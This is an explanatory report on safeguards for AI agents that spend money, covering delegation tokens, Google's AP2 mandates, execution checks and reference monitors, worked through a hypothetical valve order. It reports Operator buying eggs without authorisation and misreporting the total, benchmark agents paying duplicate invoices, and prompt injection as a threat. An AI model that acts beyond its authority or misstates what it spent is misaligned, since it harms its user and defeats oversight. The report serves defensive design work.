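# Verification, authority and recourse for AI systems that spend money and move goods

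## What changes when an AI system acts instead of advising

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions through software tools or machines, whereas a chatbot only produces text for a person to read. People and companies now use agents to buy goods, place orders with suppliers, book transport, make payments and operate equipment. Bad advice does no damage until somebody follows it, and that person has a chance to catch the error first. An agent removes that person or moves them further from the action, so the checks a careful buyer used to make have to happen elsewhere. They include proof that the agent has authority, a check before an action takes effect, limits and emergency stops, confirmation that the goods and the money arrived, and ways of putting things right afterwards. Banks, securities exchanges, freight companies and machine builders developed versions of most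 of these long ago for human staff and ordinary software.

Purchases by AI agents are growing quickly from a small base. The fraud-prevention company Forter counted 197 times as many agent orders on its network over the Black Friday weekend as in the previous year's peak season (*Agentic BFCM*, 2026), though this must be partly because there were so few in 2025. In November 2026, OpenAI launched a "Wallet" that lets agents pay by card within limits the customer sets. But Wahba (2026) reported in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* that only 23% of adults trust AI to handle transactions for them. Retailers still describe sales through agents as small.

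### How text becomes a payment

Most current agents are built on a large language model, the same kind of program that writes a chatbot's answers. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe the loop that turns the model into an agent in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*. The model plans how to make progress on its task, acts through one of its tools, observes the result, and starts again. This loop lets an agent try a second supplier when the first has no stock, but it also lets the agent repeat a mistake.

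The model still only produces text. Surrounding software, which Reid and colleagues call the harness, turns that text into actions and feeds the results back to the model. Suppose the model writes a structured request that names a payment tool, an amount of $18,000 and an account number. Nothing has happened yet, and a person or a program could delete the request without consequence. Once the harness passes it on, the bank has an instruction from its customer. The same process places an order with a supplier or moves a warehouse vehicle, though the request to move a vehicle goes to a motor controller.

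Some of these handovers are harder to inspect than others. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* describes Operator, an agent released in early 2025 that uses a web browser by taking in screenshots and responding with mouse and keyboard actions. Its click on "place order" can commit money, but the click consists of little more than a screen position, so another program can't read an amount or payee from it. Shops and agent developers have begun to use shared formats, called commerce protocols, for agent purchases. Forter found that 20% of agent orders went through one of these protocols in the week of Black Friday 2026. The rest presumably went through checkout pages built for people.

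AI agents appear to be moving from reading data to acting. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) sorted 177,436 publicly available agent tools into those that read data, those that analyse it, and those that change something outside the agent. Stein estimated that the last group, action tools, rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The estimate is based on downloads, which count installations rather than the actions that follow, and software development accounts for most downloads. Payment tools are a fast-growing exception, with higher stakes than the file editing that most action tools do.

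### The valve order

Suppose a company that makes pumps asks its purchasing agent to buy 400 valves at $45 each, book a truck to deliver them, and pay for both. The valves cost $18,000 and the freight costs $900, for a total of $18,900 against a budget of $20,000. The agent may buy only from suppliers the company has already approved, and the valves must arrive by a fixed date. The company is the agent's principal, meaning the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts.

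A human buyer could do all this in a morning, and purchasing departments already know most of what can go wrong. The agent may pick the wrong supplier, such as a cheaper one that is not on the approved list or one whose name closely resembles an approved supplier's. An invoice may arrive with altered bank details, so that the payment goes to a thief even though the amount and the goods are correct.

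A technical fault can also cause an agent to place the same order twice. The supplier's website accepts the order but times out before confirming it, so the agent tries again. The company has now bought 800 valves for $36,000. Each $18,000 order is within the $20,000 budget, so a check that looks at one order at a time approves both.

If the company has paid for 400 valves and only 360 arrive, it is missing $1,800 worth of valves and may not have the parts it needs that week. A person or machine also has to load the pallets. If an unsafe load falls on a dock worker, the failure differs in kind from the others because a refund can't repair the injury.

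### Identity, permission and judgement

When the agent contacts a supplier, the supplier needs to know who or what is making the request. Authentication establishes this, for instance through a password or a digital signature. Authorisation is a separate decision about whether that party may take a particular action. The two are easily confused because an employee with a company login usually also has a job title, a manager and a rough sense of what the job allows. An agent may have only the login. The pump maker's agent can sign in with genuine credentials and order 4,000 valves, or order from a seller nobody approved. The supplier can identify the account from the login, but not the limits the pump maker set. A signed mandate, which records what the principal allows, would provide those limits.

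An agent can have permission to make a bad purchase. An order for 400 valves at $45 each from an approved supplier is within the agent's authority even if the valves cannot withstand the pressure inside the pumps.

Visa (2026) tested 22 AI models on 15 shopping tasks, such as buying a television or a laptop. The models had to find out through conversation what the customer needed, and to buy nothing if nothing fitted. Overall, they passed 57.2% of attempts; the best model passed 82.2% and the worst 28.9%. Wahba noted that some never asked obvious questions, such as whether the television had to suit gaming. The valve order is easier in this respect because an engineer can write down the specification, whereas Visa's shoppers began with vague wishes. The failure rate therefore probably does not carry over, but in both cases a system can buy the wrong item while staying within its spending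 limit.

In early 2025, the AI agent Operator bought a dozen eggs without asking its user and misreported the total. In The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025), the user, a journalist, describes asking it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". He logged it in to grocery delivery services so it could search, which also gave it access to the credit cards he had saved there. Operator found eggs for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order, then moved on to Instacart and bought a dozen for $13.19. Delivery, service, priority and bag fees and a tip brought the bill to $31.43, but Operator reported $19.68. The journalist learned of the purchase from his credit card app.

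The account, card and address all belonged to the journalist, so the order may have looked normal to Instacart. But he had authorised the AI system only to search for eggs, not to buy them. Even if he had allowed a purchase, these eggs would have been a poor choice, because they cost more than twice as much as the first eggs, before fees.

OpenAI had meant Operator to ask for confirmation before any significant or irreversible action, including purchases. The company told The Washington Post that Operator had made a mistake, and that it was examining why the agent "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". That wording suggests that the model usually asked, and that a purchase could go ahead when it didn't. One incident with an early product can't establish a failure rate, and OpenAI said it was tightening the confirmation requirements. But it matters that the journalist got the accurate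 figure from the card company, whose record of the payment did not depend on what Operator reported.

### How much checking an action needs

Buyers don't want to approve every step, because a system that needs confirmation for each web search saves them little work. How much checking an action needs depends mostly on whether anyone can reverse it, how much is at stake, and how fast it happens.

A draft order in the pump maker's own purchasing system is easy to reverse, because anyone in the office can delete it. An $18,000 transfer to a supplier's bank is harder to reverse once it reaches settlement finality, the point after which nobody can undo it within the payment system that made it. The company then has to rely on recourse, meaning the ways a harmed party can get an action reversed or obtain compensation. It can ask the supplier for a refund or go to court (where legal liability becomes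 a separate question), but the money has already gone. Reid and colleagues call the general condition cross-boundary irreversibility. Once an action has taken effect in another organisation, the one that started it cannot take it back alone, and recourse proceeds "at human or legal speed".

Irreversible actions seem to be rare so far. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) classified 0.8% as irreversible and found signs of human involvement in 73%. These figures are a poor guide to purchasing, where the agent's job is to take a step that is hard to reverse. Software engineering made up nearly half the sample, while finance and e-commerce each made up no more than a few percent. Anthropic's own model also did the classifying, from limited context.

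The size of an order is simpler to assess. Two sample valves cost $90 and the full order costs $18,000. The agent may use the same tool and supplier for both, but a mistake on the samples is hardly worth ten minutes of a manager's time. However, 200 sample orders cost as much as the full order, so the running total has to count as well as the amount of each order.

An agent that places an order in the evening for dispatch the next morning leaves the buyer a night to notice an error. An agent stuck in the timeout fault described earlier, repeating the order once a second, would place 60 orders worth $1.08 million in a minute. The supplier's stock or the company's bank balance would probably run out sooner, but the buyer would not react in time to stop it. At that pace, either software has to do the checking or something has to slow the agent down.

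### Building checks outside the agent

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue for safeguards that do not depend on the agent behaving well. They note that much safety research works on the AI system itself, for instance by training it to follow instructions or resist manipulation. They consider this useful but insufficient, and propose "agent infrastructure", meaning technical systems and shared protocols outside the agent that shape how it interacts with everything else. They compare this to road safety, where driver training works on the driver, while traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras are part of the road. A roundabout slows drivers down whether or not they are well trained.

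They gave this infrastructure three functions. Attribution ties an agent's actions to a person or company that can answer for them, as a number plate ties a car to a driver. This requires authenticating the person or company, then linking that identity to the agent or to what it did. Attribution lets the valve supplier know that the pump maker is responsible for the order.

Shaping interactions includes what Chan and colleagues call an oversight layer, which detects when an action needs outside attention and lets a person or a trusted program reject it. Such a layer between Operator and the checkout could have held the egg order until the journalist replied. The remaining function, detecting and remedying harm, includes incident reports and "rollbacks", which void or undo an action, as banks already void fraudulent transactions.

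The proposal is more a list of research directions than a design, and it acknowledges that linking an order to a company does not settle who is liable for the order. It focuses on agents in digital environments and acknowledges that a rollback cannot undo physical harm from a robot, so such harm can only be prevented or compensated. For the pump maker's pallets, protection therefore has to come almost entirely from checks made before anything moves.

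Payments are a more promising place to start. Denton took up the idea in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, using the egg purchase as a harmless example of an agent exceeding its user's authority. Denton argues that money already flows through a fairly small number of banks and card networks, which can observe and block transactions, so they could also cap or suspend an agent's spending. Those controls would reach the pump maker's $18,000 but would do much less about the truck, since a bank can't tell how many valves are on the pallet.

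## Proving whom an agent acts for and what it may do

A login shows the valve supplier which account is ordering, but not whether a person or a program is using it, or what the pump maker has allowed. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) list what the supplier should be able to verify: that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific user, and that the user has permitted the action. They call this authenticated delegation.

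A user can already paste card details into an agent's instructions and tell it to keep to a budget. But then only the model enforces the budget, and the model may misread it or follow a prompt injection, which is text planted in a web page or message that the model mistakes for an instruction. The supplier never sees the budget, so it has no reason to question an order that exceeds it.

### Three linked tokens

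South and colleagues build on two protocols that websites already use for logins and permissions. OAuth 2.0 lets a user give one online service limited access to an account at another, for instance so that a calendar can read flight times from an airline. OpenID Connect adds information about who the user is, and a company such as Google, acting as the "OpenID Provider", vouches for it. For the valve order, their proposal would work like this:

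1. The purchasing manager logs in to the OpenID Provider, which issues an ID token, a signed file with information about the manager. Ordinary logins already use these.
2. The manager registers the purchasing agent with the provider. An agent-ID token now identifies the agent, and can also describe its abilities and limits.
3. The manager signs a delegation token, which authorises the agent to act for the manager. It can set out what the agent may do, when the permission expires, and where a supplier can check whether the manager has revoked it.
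4. The agent shows the tokens to the supplier, which checks the signatures and compares the order with the permission.

The delegation token also refers to the other two tokens, so nobody can attach it to a different user or agent. These references can be hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and it changes if any character in the file changes. The limits on what the agent may do are optional. If the manager leaves them out, the tokens link the agent to the pump maker but do not stop it from ordering 4,000 valves.

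South and colleagues give a hypothetical medical case where the description in the agent-ID token would help. A doctor uses a text-only agent on a telemedicine portal, and the agent logs in with the doctor's basic credentials. The portal gives it every patient record, including a specialist's video assessment that it cannot process. The agent produces a diagnosis without the video, and the doctor overlooks the standard caveat at the end. If the credential had recorded that the agent handled only text, the portal could have asked a person to review the video.

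Revoking a token early is harder than letting it expire. Suppose the manager signs a delegation token that runs until Friday, then learns on Wednesday that the agent has been misreading prices. The manager can revoke the token with the provider, but the agent still has the file, and its signature is still valid. The supplier learns of the revocation only if it checks with the provider. South and colleagues note that an agent could skip the full login procedure and present its token directly, which is faster but leaves the supplier less sure that the token is still current. A token that expires after an hour limits the damage from a missed revocation to that hour, but requires more frequent approvals.

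The full procedure also has drawbacks. It can require a separate sign-in at each supplier, and it lets the OpenID Provider see which suppliers the agent deals with. South and colleagues suggest verifiable credentials as an alternative. These are signed statements that the agent can show directly to a supplier, revealing only the parts the supplier needs. They protect privacy better, but developers would have to do extra work to make functions such as revocation run at scale.

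### Turning an instruction into limits

The manager might tell the agent to "buy valves for the new pump from our usual suppliers". A colleague would understand this, but software can't enforce "usual". South and colleagues therefore recommend writing limits in a structured format that non-AI software can check, such as a list of supplier numbers. This works best for resources, meaning the data, accounts and tools an agent may use, because a program can compare each request with a list and block access to the payroll folder, for example. It is harder to write rules for tasks such as "negotiate a sensible delivery date".

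So that people don't have to write the rules themselves, South and colleagues propose having a language model draft them from a plain instruction for the user to review. The model might turn a manager's phrase "our usual suppliers" into five supplier numbers for the manager to confirm. But the manager could miss a wrong number, especially in a long list, and a prompt injection could lead the model to draft wider permissions than the manager wanted. South and colleagues acknowledge both problems but leave testing these translations to future work, so they give no error rate.

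Making the limits visible can also affect who is legally responsible for an agent's acts. Agency law covers people acting on behalf of others. Under its doctrine of apparent authority, a principal can be responsible for an agent's act if a reasonable outsider would have thought the agent had permission, even if it had none. This spares sellers from investigating every buyer. A supplier that receives an order for 4,000 valves through the pump maker's genuine account might try to rely on the doctrine, although South and colleagues consider it uncertain how it will adapt to AI agents. If the order comes with a token that permits 400, the supplier can hardly argue that 4,000 looked authorised. The buyer may therefore gain more from the check than the seller who has to carry it out, which could slow adoption.

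### When one agent hires another

The purchasing agent might ask a freight company's agent to book the truck. The freight agent then needs only enough of the pump maker's authority to spend $900 on one delivery. If the purchasing agent hands over its own credentials, the freight agent gets access to the whole $20,000 budget.

South and colleagues describe a project-management agent, Alice, that needs financial data from an accounting agent, Bob. Alice sends the request with a plain-language description of what the user has authorised. Bob replies with a structured version of those limits, such as read-only access to one dataset and two of its columns. Either the user or Alice approves this version, and the system logs it. Bob can later supply a receipt of what it did and which data it used. For the truck, the freight agent's reply would list the pickup address, the destination and a maximum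 of $900, so a misunderstanding could be caught before booking.

This is only as good as Alice's approval of Bob's version. If Alice misunderstood the user, the approval repeats the mistake. Enforcing the limits may also depend on another company's software, and South and colleagues call that company's reliability a "critical point of failure". Revocation also gets harder, because cancelling the purchasing agent's authority does little good if the freight agent can still book trucks with what it received earlier.

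### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

The Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is a more detailed design for purchases. Google announced it in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, whose working groups are continuing to standardise it. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides a purchase among five roles.

| Role | In the valve order | Its part in the checks |
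|---|---|---|
| Shopping Agent | The pump maker's purchasing agent | Assembles the order and presents the mandates |
| Trusted Surface | The manager's approval screen | Shows the manager the terms and obtains consent before signing |
| Credential Provider | The company holding the pump maker's payment details | Verifies the Payment Mandate before releasing a payment token |
| Merchant | The valve supplier | Verifies the Checkout Mandate against its own basket |
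| Merchant Payment Processor | The supplier's payment company | Verifies that the payment token belongs to this basket |

The approval screen must not use a language model. Other parties may use one to communicate, but verification must run in deterministic code, which always gives the same answer for the same input. The specification treats "the Agent itself" as "a potential attacker", so it does not rely on the agent to report the terms honestly. One company can fill several or all of the five roles, which makes the checks less independent than the table suggests.

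Two signed records carry the authority. The Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the supplier. The Payment Mandate covers the money and goes to the credential provider, the supplier's payment processor and, where there is one, the payment network. (AP2's *Core Concepts* describes an earlier version with a "Cart Mandate" for purchases the user approves on the spot and an "Intent Mandate" for purchases in the user's absence. Version 0.2 uses different names and a different structure.)

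A hash ties the payment to the basket. The supplier writes the basket into a file and signs it. The sample file in AP2's *Checkout Mandate* lists a pair of sneakers, their $199 price, the shipping terms and a 30-day return policy. Both mandates include the file's hash. If somebody changes the basket from 400 valves to 360 after approval, the new file's hash won't match the one in the mandates, so the approved payment doesn't apply to the new basket.

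This partly solves the problem that a bank can't check how many valves were ordered. The credential provider still sees only the amount, the payee and a hash, but the supplier can check the quantity. However, the supplier profits from a larger order. A careless or dishonest supplier could skip the check, and the buyer might not find out until too many valves arrived.

### Approving a basket or approving limits

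AP2's *Flow Examples* describes the protocol's human-present and autonomous modes. In human-present mode, the agent fills a basket and the supplier returns a signed copy. The manager sees the final order on the approval screen and confirms it, perhaps with a fingerprint. The screen's software then signs a closed Checkout Mandate and a closed Payment Mandate, where "closed" means they apply to one particular basket.

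The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider and receives a payment token. It passes the token and the Checkout Mandate to the supplier, which compares the mandate with the basket and starts the payment. The payment processor checks that the token fits the basket. The supplier and the processor then each issue a signed receipt. As AP2's specification acknowledges, an ordinary online checkout can often replace this process, because the buyer is there to approve the purchase.

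In autonomous mode, the manager signs "open" mandates before a basket exists. Each contains constraints on what the agent may buy and pay, along with the agent's public key. The agent signs with the matching private key, and others use the public key to verify its signatures. Someone who steals an open mandate therefore can't use it without the agent's private key.

The manager can now leave. When the agent finds a basket that seems to meet the constraints, it signs the closed mandates itself and presents them with the open ones. Each company that verifies them checks the signature on the open mandate, the agent's signature on the closed mandate, and every constraint it receives. A company whose software doesn't recognise a constraint must treat that constraint as failed. The supplier or credential provider can also send the purchase back to the manager for direct approval, which turns it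 into a human-present purchase.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* allows two ways to sign an open mandate. The user can sign with a digital credential from a bank or another outside issuer, which works with many different agents. Or the company that provides the agent can sign for the user after obtaining consent on its own approval screen. The second arrangement is simpler, but suppliers have to trust each agent provider separately. The signature is also weaker evidence, because the provider is vouching for the user's approval. AP2 requires the provider to keep its signing key inaccessible to the agent, because an agent with that key could sign its own mandate.

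### The valve order in autonomous mode

For the 400 valves, the manager could sign an open Checkout Mandate with these constraints for the supplier to check:

- **Merchant:** either of two named suppliers from the approved list.
- **Line item:** the valve's part number, in a quantity of 400.

The open Payment Mandate would contain these constraints for the credential provider:

- **Amount:** at most $18,000.
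- **Payee:** one of the same two suppliers.
- **Reference:** the hash of the open Checkout Mandate, so the agent can't use the payment permission for something else.

Both mandates would also contain the agent's public key and an expiry time. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task, and its sample mandates last one hour.

Suppose an approved supplier offers 400 of the right valves at $45 each. The supplier's software confirms that the supplier is on the list and that the part number and quantity are right, so the Checkout Mandate passes. The credential provider sees an $18,000 payment to an allowed payee and releases the token. The order goes through without anyone at the pump maker having to look at it again.

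Suppose the price has risen to $47 and the agent tries to buy anyway. The supplier's checks still pass, because the merchant, part number and quantity haven't changed. But the payment is now $18,800, which is over the manager's limit for the valves, so the credential provider refuses to release the token. With $900 for the truck, the total would have been $19,700, which is within the company's $20,000 budget. If the manager had entered the whole budget as the limit for the valves, the order would have passed at any price up to $50 each.

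AP2's Checkout Mandate has no constraint for the price of a single item. The $18,000 limit on the total is enough here because the quantity must be exactly 400, although any tax or delivery charge in the supplier's total would also count towards it. The mandate also has no constraint for the delivery date, even though late valves may be useless to the pump maker. Companies can define new constraints, but a supplier whose software doesn't recognise a new date constraint would have to reject the order or ask the manager to approve it. The agent also can't buy 200 valves from each supplier under this mandate, because AP2 doesn't support splitting a mandate across several baskets. According to AP2's documentation, any future support for splitting would have to prevent duplicate orders.

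Developers could also mistake the units of a spending limit. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines the amount limit in whole cents, so $18,000 is written as 1800000. But the example beside that definition uses 100.50, which looks like dollars, and the example for a separate budget constraint uses 1000.00. A developer who enters 18000 as the amount limit authorises only $180, and the order fails harmlessly. If the developer enters cents but the credential provider's software expects dollars, an $18,000 limit becomes $1.8 million.

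The truck needs its own pair of mandates, with the freight company as merchant and a limit of $900. If the agent uses each pair once, it can't spend more than $18,900 in total.

### Using the same mandate twice

It is important that the agent uses each pair only once. Under AP2, a shopping agent must not present an open mandate again unless it has received a rejection receipt for the previous attempt. After the timeout described earlier, the agent has no such receipt, so if it follows this rule, it does not try again and the company gets 400 valves.

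A faulty agent might ignore the rule, sign a second closed mandate and order another 400. Each order would meet the quantity and amount constraints by itself. The credential provider might notice that it had seen the open mandate before, but the specification's steps for verifying a one-off purchase don't include checking for earlier uses. So preventing double orders depends largely on the agent's side following the rule, even though AP2 otherwise treats the agent as a potential attacker.

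AP2 suggests putting ordinary code between the agent and its private key to inspect each closed mandate before signing it. This check would run inside the paying firm and could refuse to sign for the same order twice. The pump maker could also ask the credential provider to track the total paid. AP2's budget constraint, intended for mandates that the agent may use repeatedly, requires a running total of earlier payments. With a budget of $18,000, the first order would use up the full amount and the second would fail. This presumably works only if both requests reach the same credential provider, or providers that share their totals.

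### What AP2 leaves to others

Version 0.2 does not cover delegation from one shopping agent to another, although the specification describes it as possible in principle. The purchasing agent in the earlier example therefore has no standard way to give the freight agent authority to spend $900. For now, the manager would have to approve the truck separately, as in the valve example, or use another system to pass the authority on.

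AP2 explains how to verify the evidence in a dispute, by recalculating the basket's hash and matching the receipts to the mandates. If the supplier delivers 360 valves, the pump maker can show that the signed basket contained 400. But AP2 doesn't specify how to resolve the dispute, how long each party must keep its records, or how others can obtain them. The records also can't establish who should pay when a valid mandate leads to a bad purchase.

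AP2 leaves identifying agents to the commerce protocol around it, which handles catalogues and baskets. AP2's documentation describes it as a way to constrain agents without having to trust them, though a supplier may still want to deal only with agents it knows. South and colleagues put more weight on identity and propose a separate token for each agent. A supplier would probably want both a mandate and an identity token, since a mandate limits one purchase but doesn't show whether the agent has caused trouble elsewhere.

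Card networks can help here because they connect many buyers and sellers. Under AP2, a credential provider may share the Payment Mandate with the network and receive a token that works only for that purchase. The transaction may also carry a signal that an AI agent was involved, so that the network and the card's issuer can take this into account. Knowing which agent was involved would be more useful.

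### A signature does not prove understanding

A grocery service that required a Checkout Mandate would have refused Operator's unapproved egg order. But this protection works only at shops that require mandates, and judging by Forter's figures, most agent orders in late 2026 still bypassed the shared commerce protocols.

Mandates protect much less against an agent that misunderstands what its user wants. Under AP2, the agent writes the terms that the user approves, and the specification doesn't cover how the agent arrives at them. Suppose the agent mistakenly looks up the part number of a valve that can't withstand the pressure inside the pump. The approval screen shows a plausible product name, 400 units and $18,000, and the manager signs. Every later check passes because the order matches the mandate.

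AP2's documentation presents signed approval as its answer to AI "hallucination", in which a model makes something up. In autonomous mode, the agent must also restate the request to the user as it has interpreted it. These steps should catch some errors, and they do prevent the agent from going beyond the signed terms. But the user must still notice any mistake in those terms, and a purchasing manager may not know the pressure rating. An engineer could check the part number, or the company could load it from an approved parts list so that the agent doesn't have to look it up.

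The agent can also make a poor choice within correct terms. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) gives the example of a request to "book a good hotel in New York", which could lead to a much more expensive booking than the user expected. A mandate with a list of hotels and a maximum price would limit the bill, but the agent could still pick the most expensive room allowed. A hotel might also plant instructions on its web page to make the agent choose it. The valve order carries less of this risk because it fixes the part number, quantity and total, leaving the agent to choose little more than the supplier and the time. Mandates therefore seem better suited to purchases that a buyer can specify in detail than to the open-ended errands that make agents attractive to consumers.

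### The AI AGENT Act

A US Senate bill would give consumers a right to use agents on large online platforms and would ask a government body to find or write standards for delegation. Senator Mark Warner published a discussion draft in June 2026 and introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July. The *Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act of 2026*, or AI AGENT Act, is officially intended to promote competition and make it cheaper for consumers to switch between online services.

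The bill calls the agents it covers "custodial user agents". The June draft's definition, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation*, begins "a software-based agent that is expressly authorized by a user". The draft applied to platforms with at least 50 million US customers or subscribers. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's analysis of the bill as introduced, users could appoint such agents to shop, post content and change account settings for them. The platforms would have to provide an interface for agents on fair and non-discriminatory terms, and could not simply exclude agents from other companies.

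In return, agent providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, which could remove those that broke the rules. The agents would owe their users duties similar to a trustee's, such as following the user's instructions, avoiding self-dealing and keeping auditable records in real time. Consumers could not waive these duties.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would identify open protocols for delegating and revoking limited authority, and for verifying an agent's identity, registration and actions. It would develop a standard where no suitable protocol existed. AP2 already provides some of these functions, but it leaves agent identity to other protocols, and its advice on managing active mandates falls well short of a shared revocation system.

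Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill doesn't settle when an agent can legally bind its user, or how to divide losses when an agent with valid credentials acts without authorisation. Mandates alone can't settle these questions either. The bill would probably not help the pump maker. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026), a summary of the June draft, describes a framework for individuals to appoint agents, and a valve supplier is unlikely to have 50 million customers. But suppliers might still adopt a standard that NIST chose for consumer platforms, because software companies would already support it. Davis Wright Tremaine lists the bill as pending before the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation.

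### The algorithms behind the signatures

All of these schemes assume that nobody can forge a signature. An attacker who forged the manager's signature could write an open mandate for any amount and name their own agent in it. The credential provider would find a valid signature and constraints that matched the order, so it would have no reason to refuse.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had independently discovered weaknesses in some cryptographic methods on which internet security relies, while testing unreleased AI models. Because these weaknesses are mathematical, bug fixes won't remove them. The companies said the public faced no immediate threat and that the weaknesses didn't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which use newer algorithms based on different mathematics. They plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027.

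The announcement doesn't include the names of the algorithms, so it's unclear whether the newly found weaknesses concern agent mandates. According to the documentation of the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which can handle the basket and checkout around AP2, AP2 version 0.2 requires ECDSA signatures. ECDSA is a common algorithm that predates the post-quantum standards, but this doesn't show that the weaknesses affect it.

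Developers of these protocols would still be wise to make the signature algorithm easy to replace. An open mandate for the valves may expire within an hour, but the pump maker could need it as evidence in a dispute months later. If forging that kind of signature had become possible by then, the supplier could claim the mandate was fake. A trustworthy record of when each party received the mandate could show that the signature existed before anyone could forge it.

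## The check between an agent's proposal and its execution

A mandate sets out what the pump maker's agent may do, but software has to compare each order with the mandate and stop those that don't fit. An execution check is software outside the AI model that must approve an action before it can take effect. Suppliers and payment companies run checks like this when they verify an AP2 mandate. The pump maker also needs its own check, because neither the supplier nor the bank knows what the company's other agents are ordering at the same time.

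### Why an instruction is not a control

If a company puts a spending limit only in the agent's prompt (the text the model reads before it starts work), only the model enforces the limit. A model that misreads the limit or follows a prompt injection can request a $36,000 payment, and an ordinary harness will pass the request on.

Models also differ in how carefully they spend. In the payment tests of *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026), three leading models each passed 79 of 80 tasks. But when sellers asked agents to pay again for data the agents had already bought, Claude Opus 5.5 declined all nine requests and Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine. A company that switched models could start paying duplicate invoices even if it kept the same prompt.

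A refund test in *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) shows the difference between an agent obeying a limit and software enforcing it. A customer-service agent with a $500 limit receives a request for a $1,200 refund. It should refund nothing and pass the request to someone with more authority. In two setups without an enforced limit, the agent did this in 54 and 57 of 60 runs, but nothing in the software would have stopped the full refund if the model had tried to issue it. Another setup enforced the limit in software, so its agents couldn't refund $1,200, but they still issued nine smaller refunds that the limit allowed. To stop those, the software would also have to check for a manager's approval.

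### Reference monitors and least privilege

Security engineers faced this problem with ordinary programs decades ago and developed the reference monitor, software that decides whether each request may go ahead. No request can bypass it, nobody can alter it, and it is small enough to examine thoroughly. *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (Gong, Samawi and Medda, 2026) traces the idea to a 1972 report by James Anderson for the US Air Force.

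Whether every request passes through the check depends largely on who holds the credentials. If the check holds the only password to the pump maker's bank account, the agent can't pay anyone from that account without going through the check. But if the agent also has a browser with a saved company card, it can buy valves at an ordinary checkout without the check ever receiving the order.

The tool that carries out an action can close this gap by rejecting anything without a signed approval. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a product that works this way. In Fatmi's tests, none of 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly succeeded, and the check typically added about two milliseconds. Fatmi works for the company that makes Faramesh and ran the tests on a single computer. Fatmi also reports "coverage" of 0.9993 in normal operation, which by the paper's definition means that about 7 in 10,000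 attempts ran without a valid approval. That is hard to reconcile with the other results. Fatmi attributes it to faults and malformed requests deliberately included in the test.

Many tools don't check who is calling them. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) cites a survey of 7,973 live servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common format for connecting agents to other software. About 41% offered tools without any authentication, so those tools can't distinguish a request that passed the owner's check from one that bypassed it.

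The check itself can contain mistakes, which a reviewer can find far more easily in a short program than in a large one. A reviewer can't search a language model for mistakes in the same way. *Concordat* (2026) describes software in which an agent that hands work to another agent also hands over part of its budget. An early version accepted negative amounts, so the pump maker's agent could have "given" a freight agent minus $5,000 and raised its own budget from $20,000 to $25,000. The developers fixed this in the next release.

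Under the companion idea of least privilege, each program should have only the permissions its task requires. The purchasing agent needs permission to order from approved suppliers, but not to access the payroll. Wei and Xiong point out that this assumes somebody knows in advance what the task requires, whereas an agent plans as it goes. An agent that has to write a report could work from local files or send the same files to an outside analysis service. The second plan needs permission to disclose the files, which the task itself does not require.

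Permissions for whole tools are also too broad. Permission to send email doesn't limit what the agent sends or to whom. Wei and Xiong propose stating authority in terms of effects, such as money spent or data disclosed. Under their approach, the pump maker would permit "up to $18,000 to either of two suppliers for this part" instead of "use of the payment tool". They set out the theory in detail but haven't measured how it works in practice.

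### Separating the proposal from the authority

Gong and colleagues apply these ideas to agents that handle money. They call their design Authority-Inference Separation. "Inference" is the process by which a model produces its output, and the design keeps it in separate software from the authority to act. The valve payment would go through these steps:

1. **Typed proposal.** The agent fills in a form with fixed fields, including the amount, recipient and payment route. Each field accepts only one kind of value, so the agent can't write "about $18,000" as the amount. It can attach its reasons, but they have no bearing on the decision.
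2. **Fixed rules.** Separate deterministic software, with no language model in it, compares the form with the mandate, the current policy, the spending limits and any human approval the policy requires. If the software can't reach information it needs, it refuses.
3. **Single-use token.** If every rule passes, the software issues a signed token for this payment alone. It fixes the amount, recipient, payment route and policy version, and it has an expiry time. It also contains a nonce, a number that the system accepts only once.
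4. **Independent verification.** The program that connects to the bank checks the token again and compares it with the payment it is about to send. It doesn't rely on the agent's statement that somebody approved the payment.
5. **Record.** The software stores the decision with a reason code and the information behind it, so that an auditor can repeat the decision later.

Gong and colleagues write the final decision as a conjunction, meaning a list of conditions that must all hold:

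**Execute(I, t) = 1 ⇔ Verify(τ) = 1 ∧ Bind(τ, h(I)) = 1 ∧ t < t_exp ∧ Unused(n_τ) = 1**

Here I is the proposal, t is the current time and τ is the token. The payment goes ahead only if the token is authentic, it matches the proposal's hash h(I), its expiry time t_exp hasn't passed, and nobody has used its nonce n_τ. The symbol ∧ means "and", so any failed condition blocks the payment. When a payment goes through, the system marks the nonce as used in the same step.

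The matching condition protects against substitution, where someone changes an action after its approval. If a thief replaces the supplier's account number after the token is created, the hash changes and the bank connection rejects the payment. But if the false account number was already on the invoice when the agent filled in the form, the token matches the thief's account. The rules in step 2 have to catch that case by comparing the account number with the one on file for the supplier.

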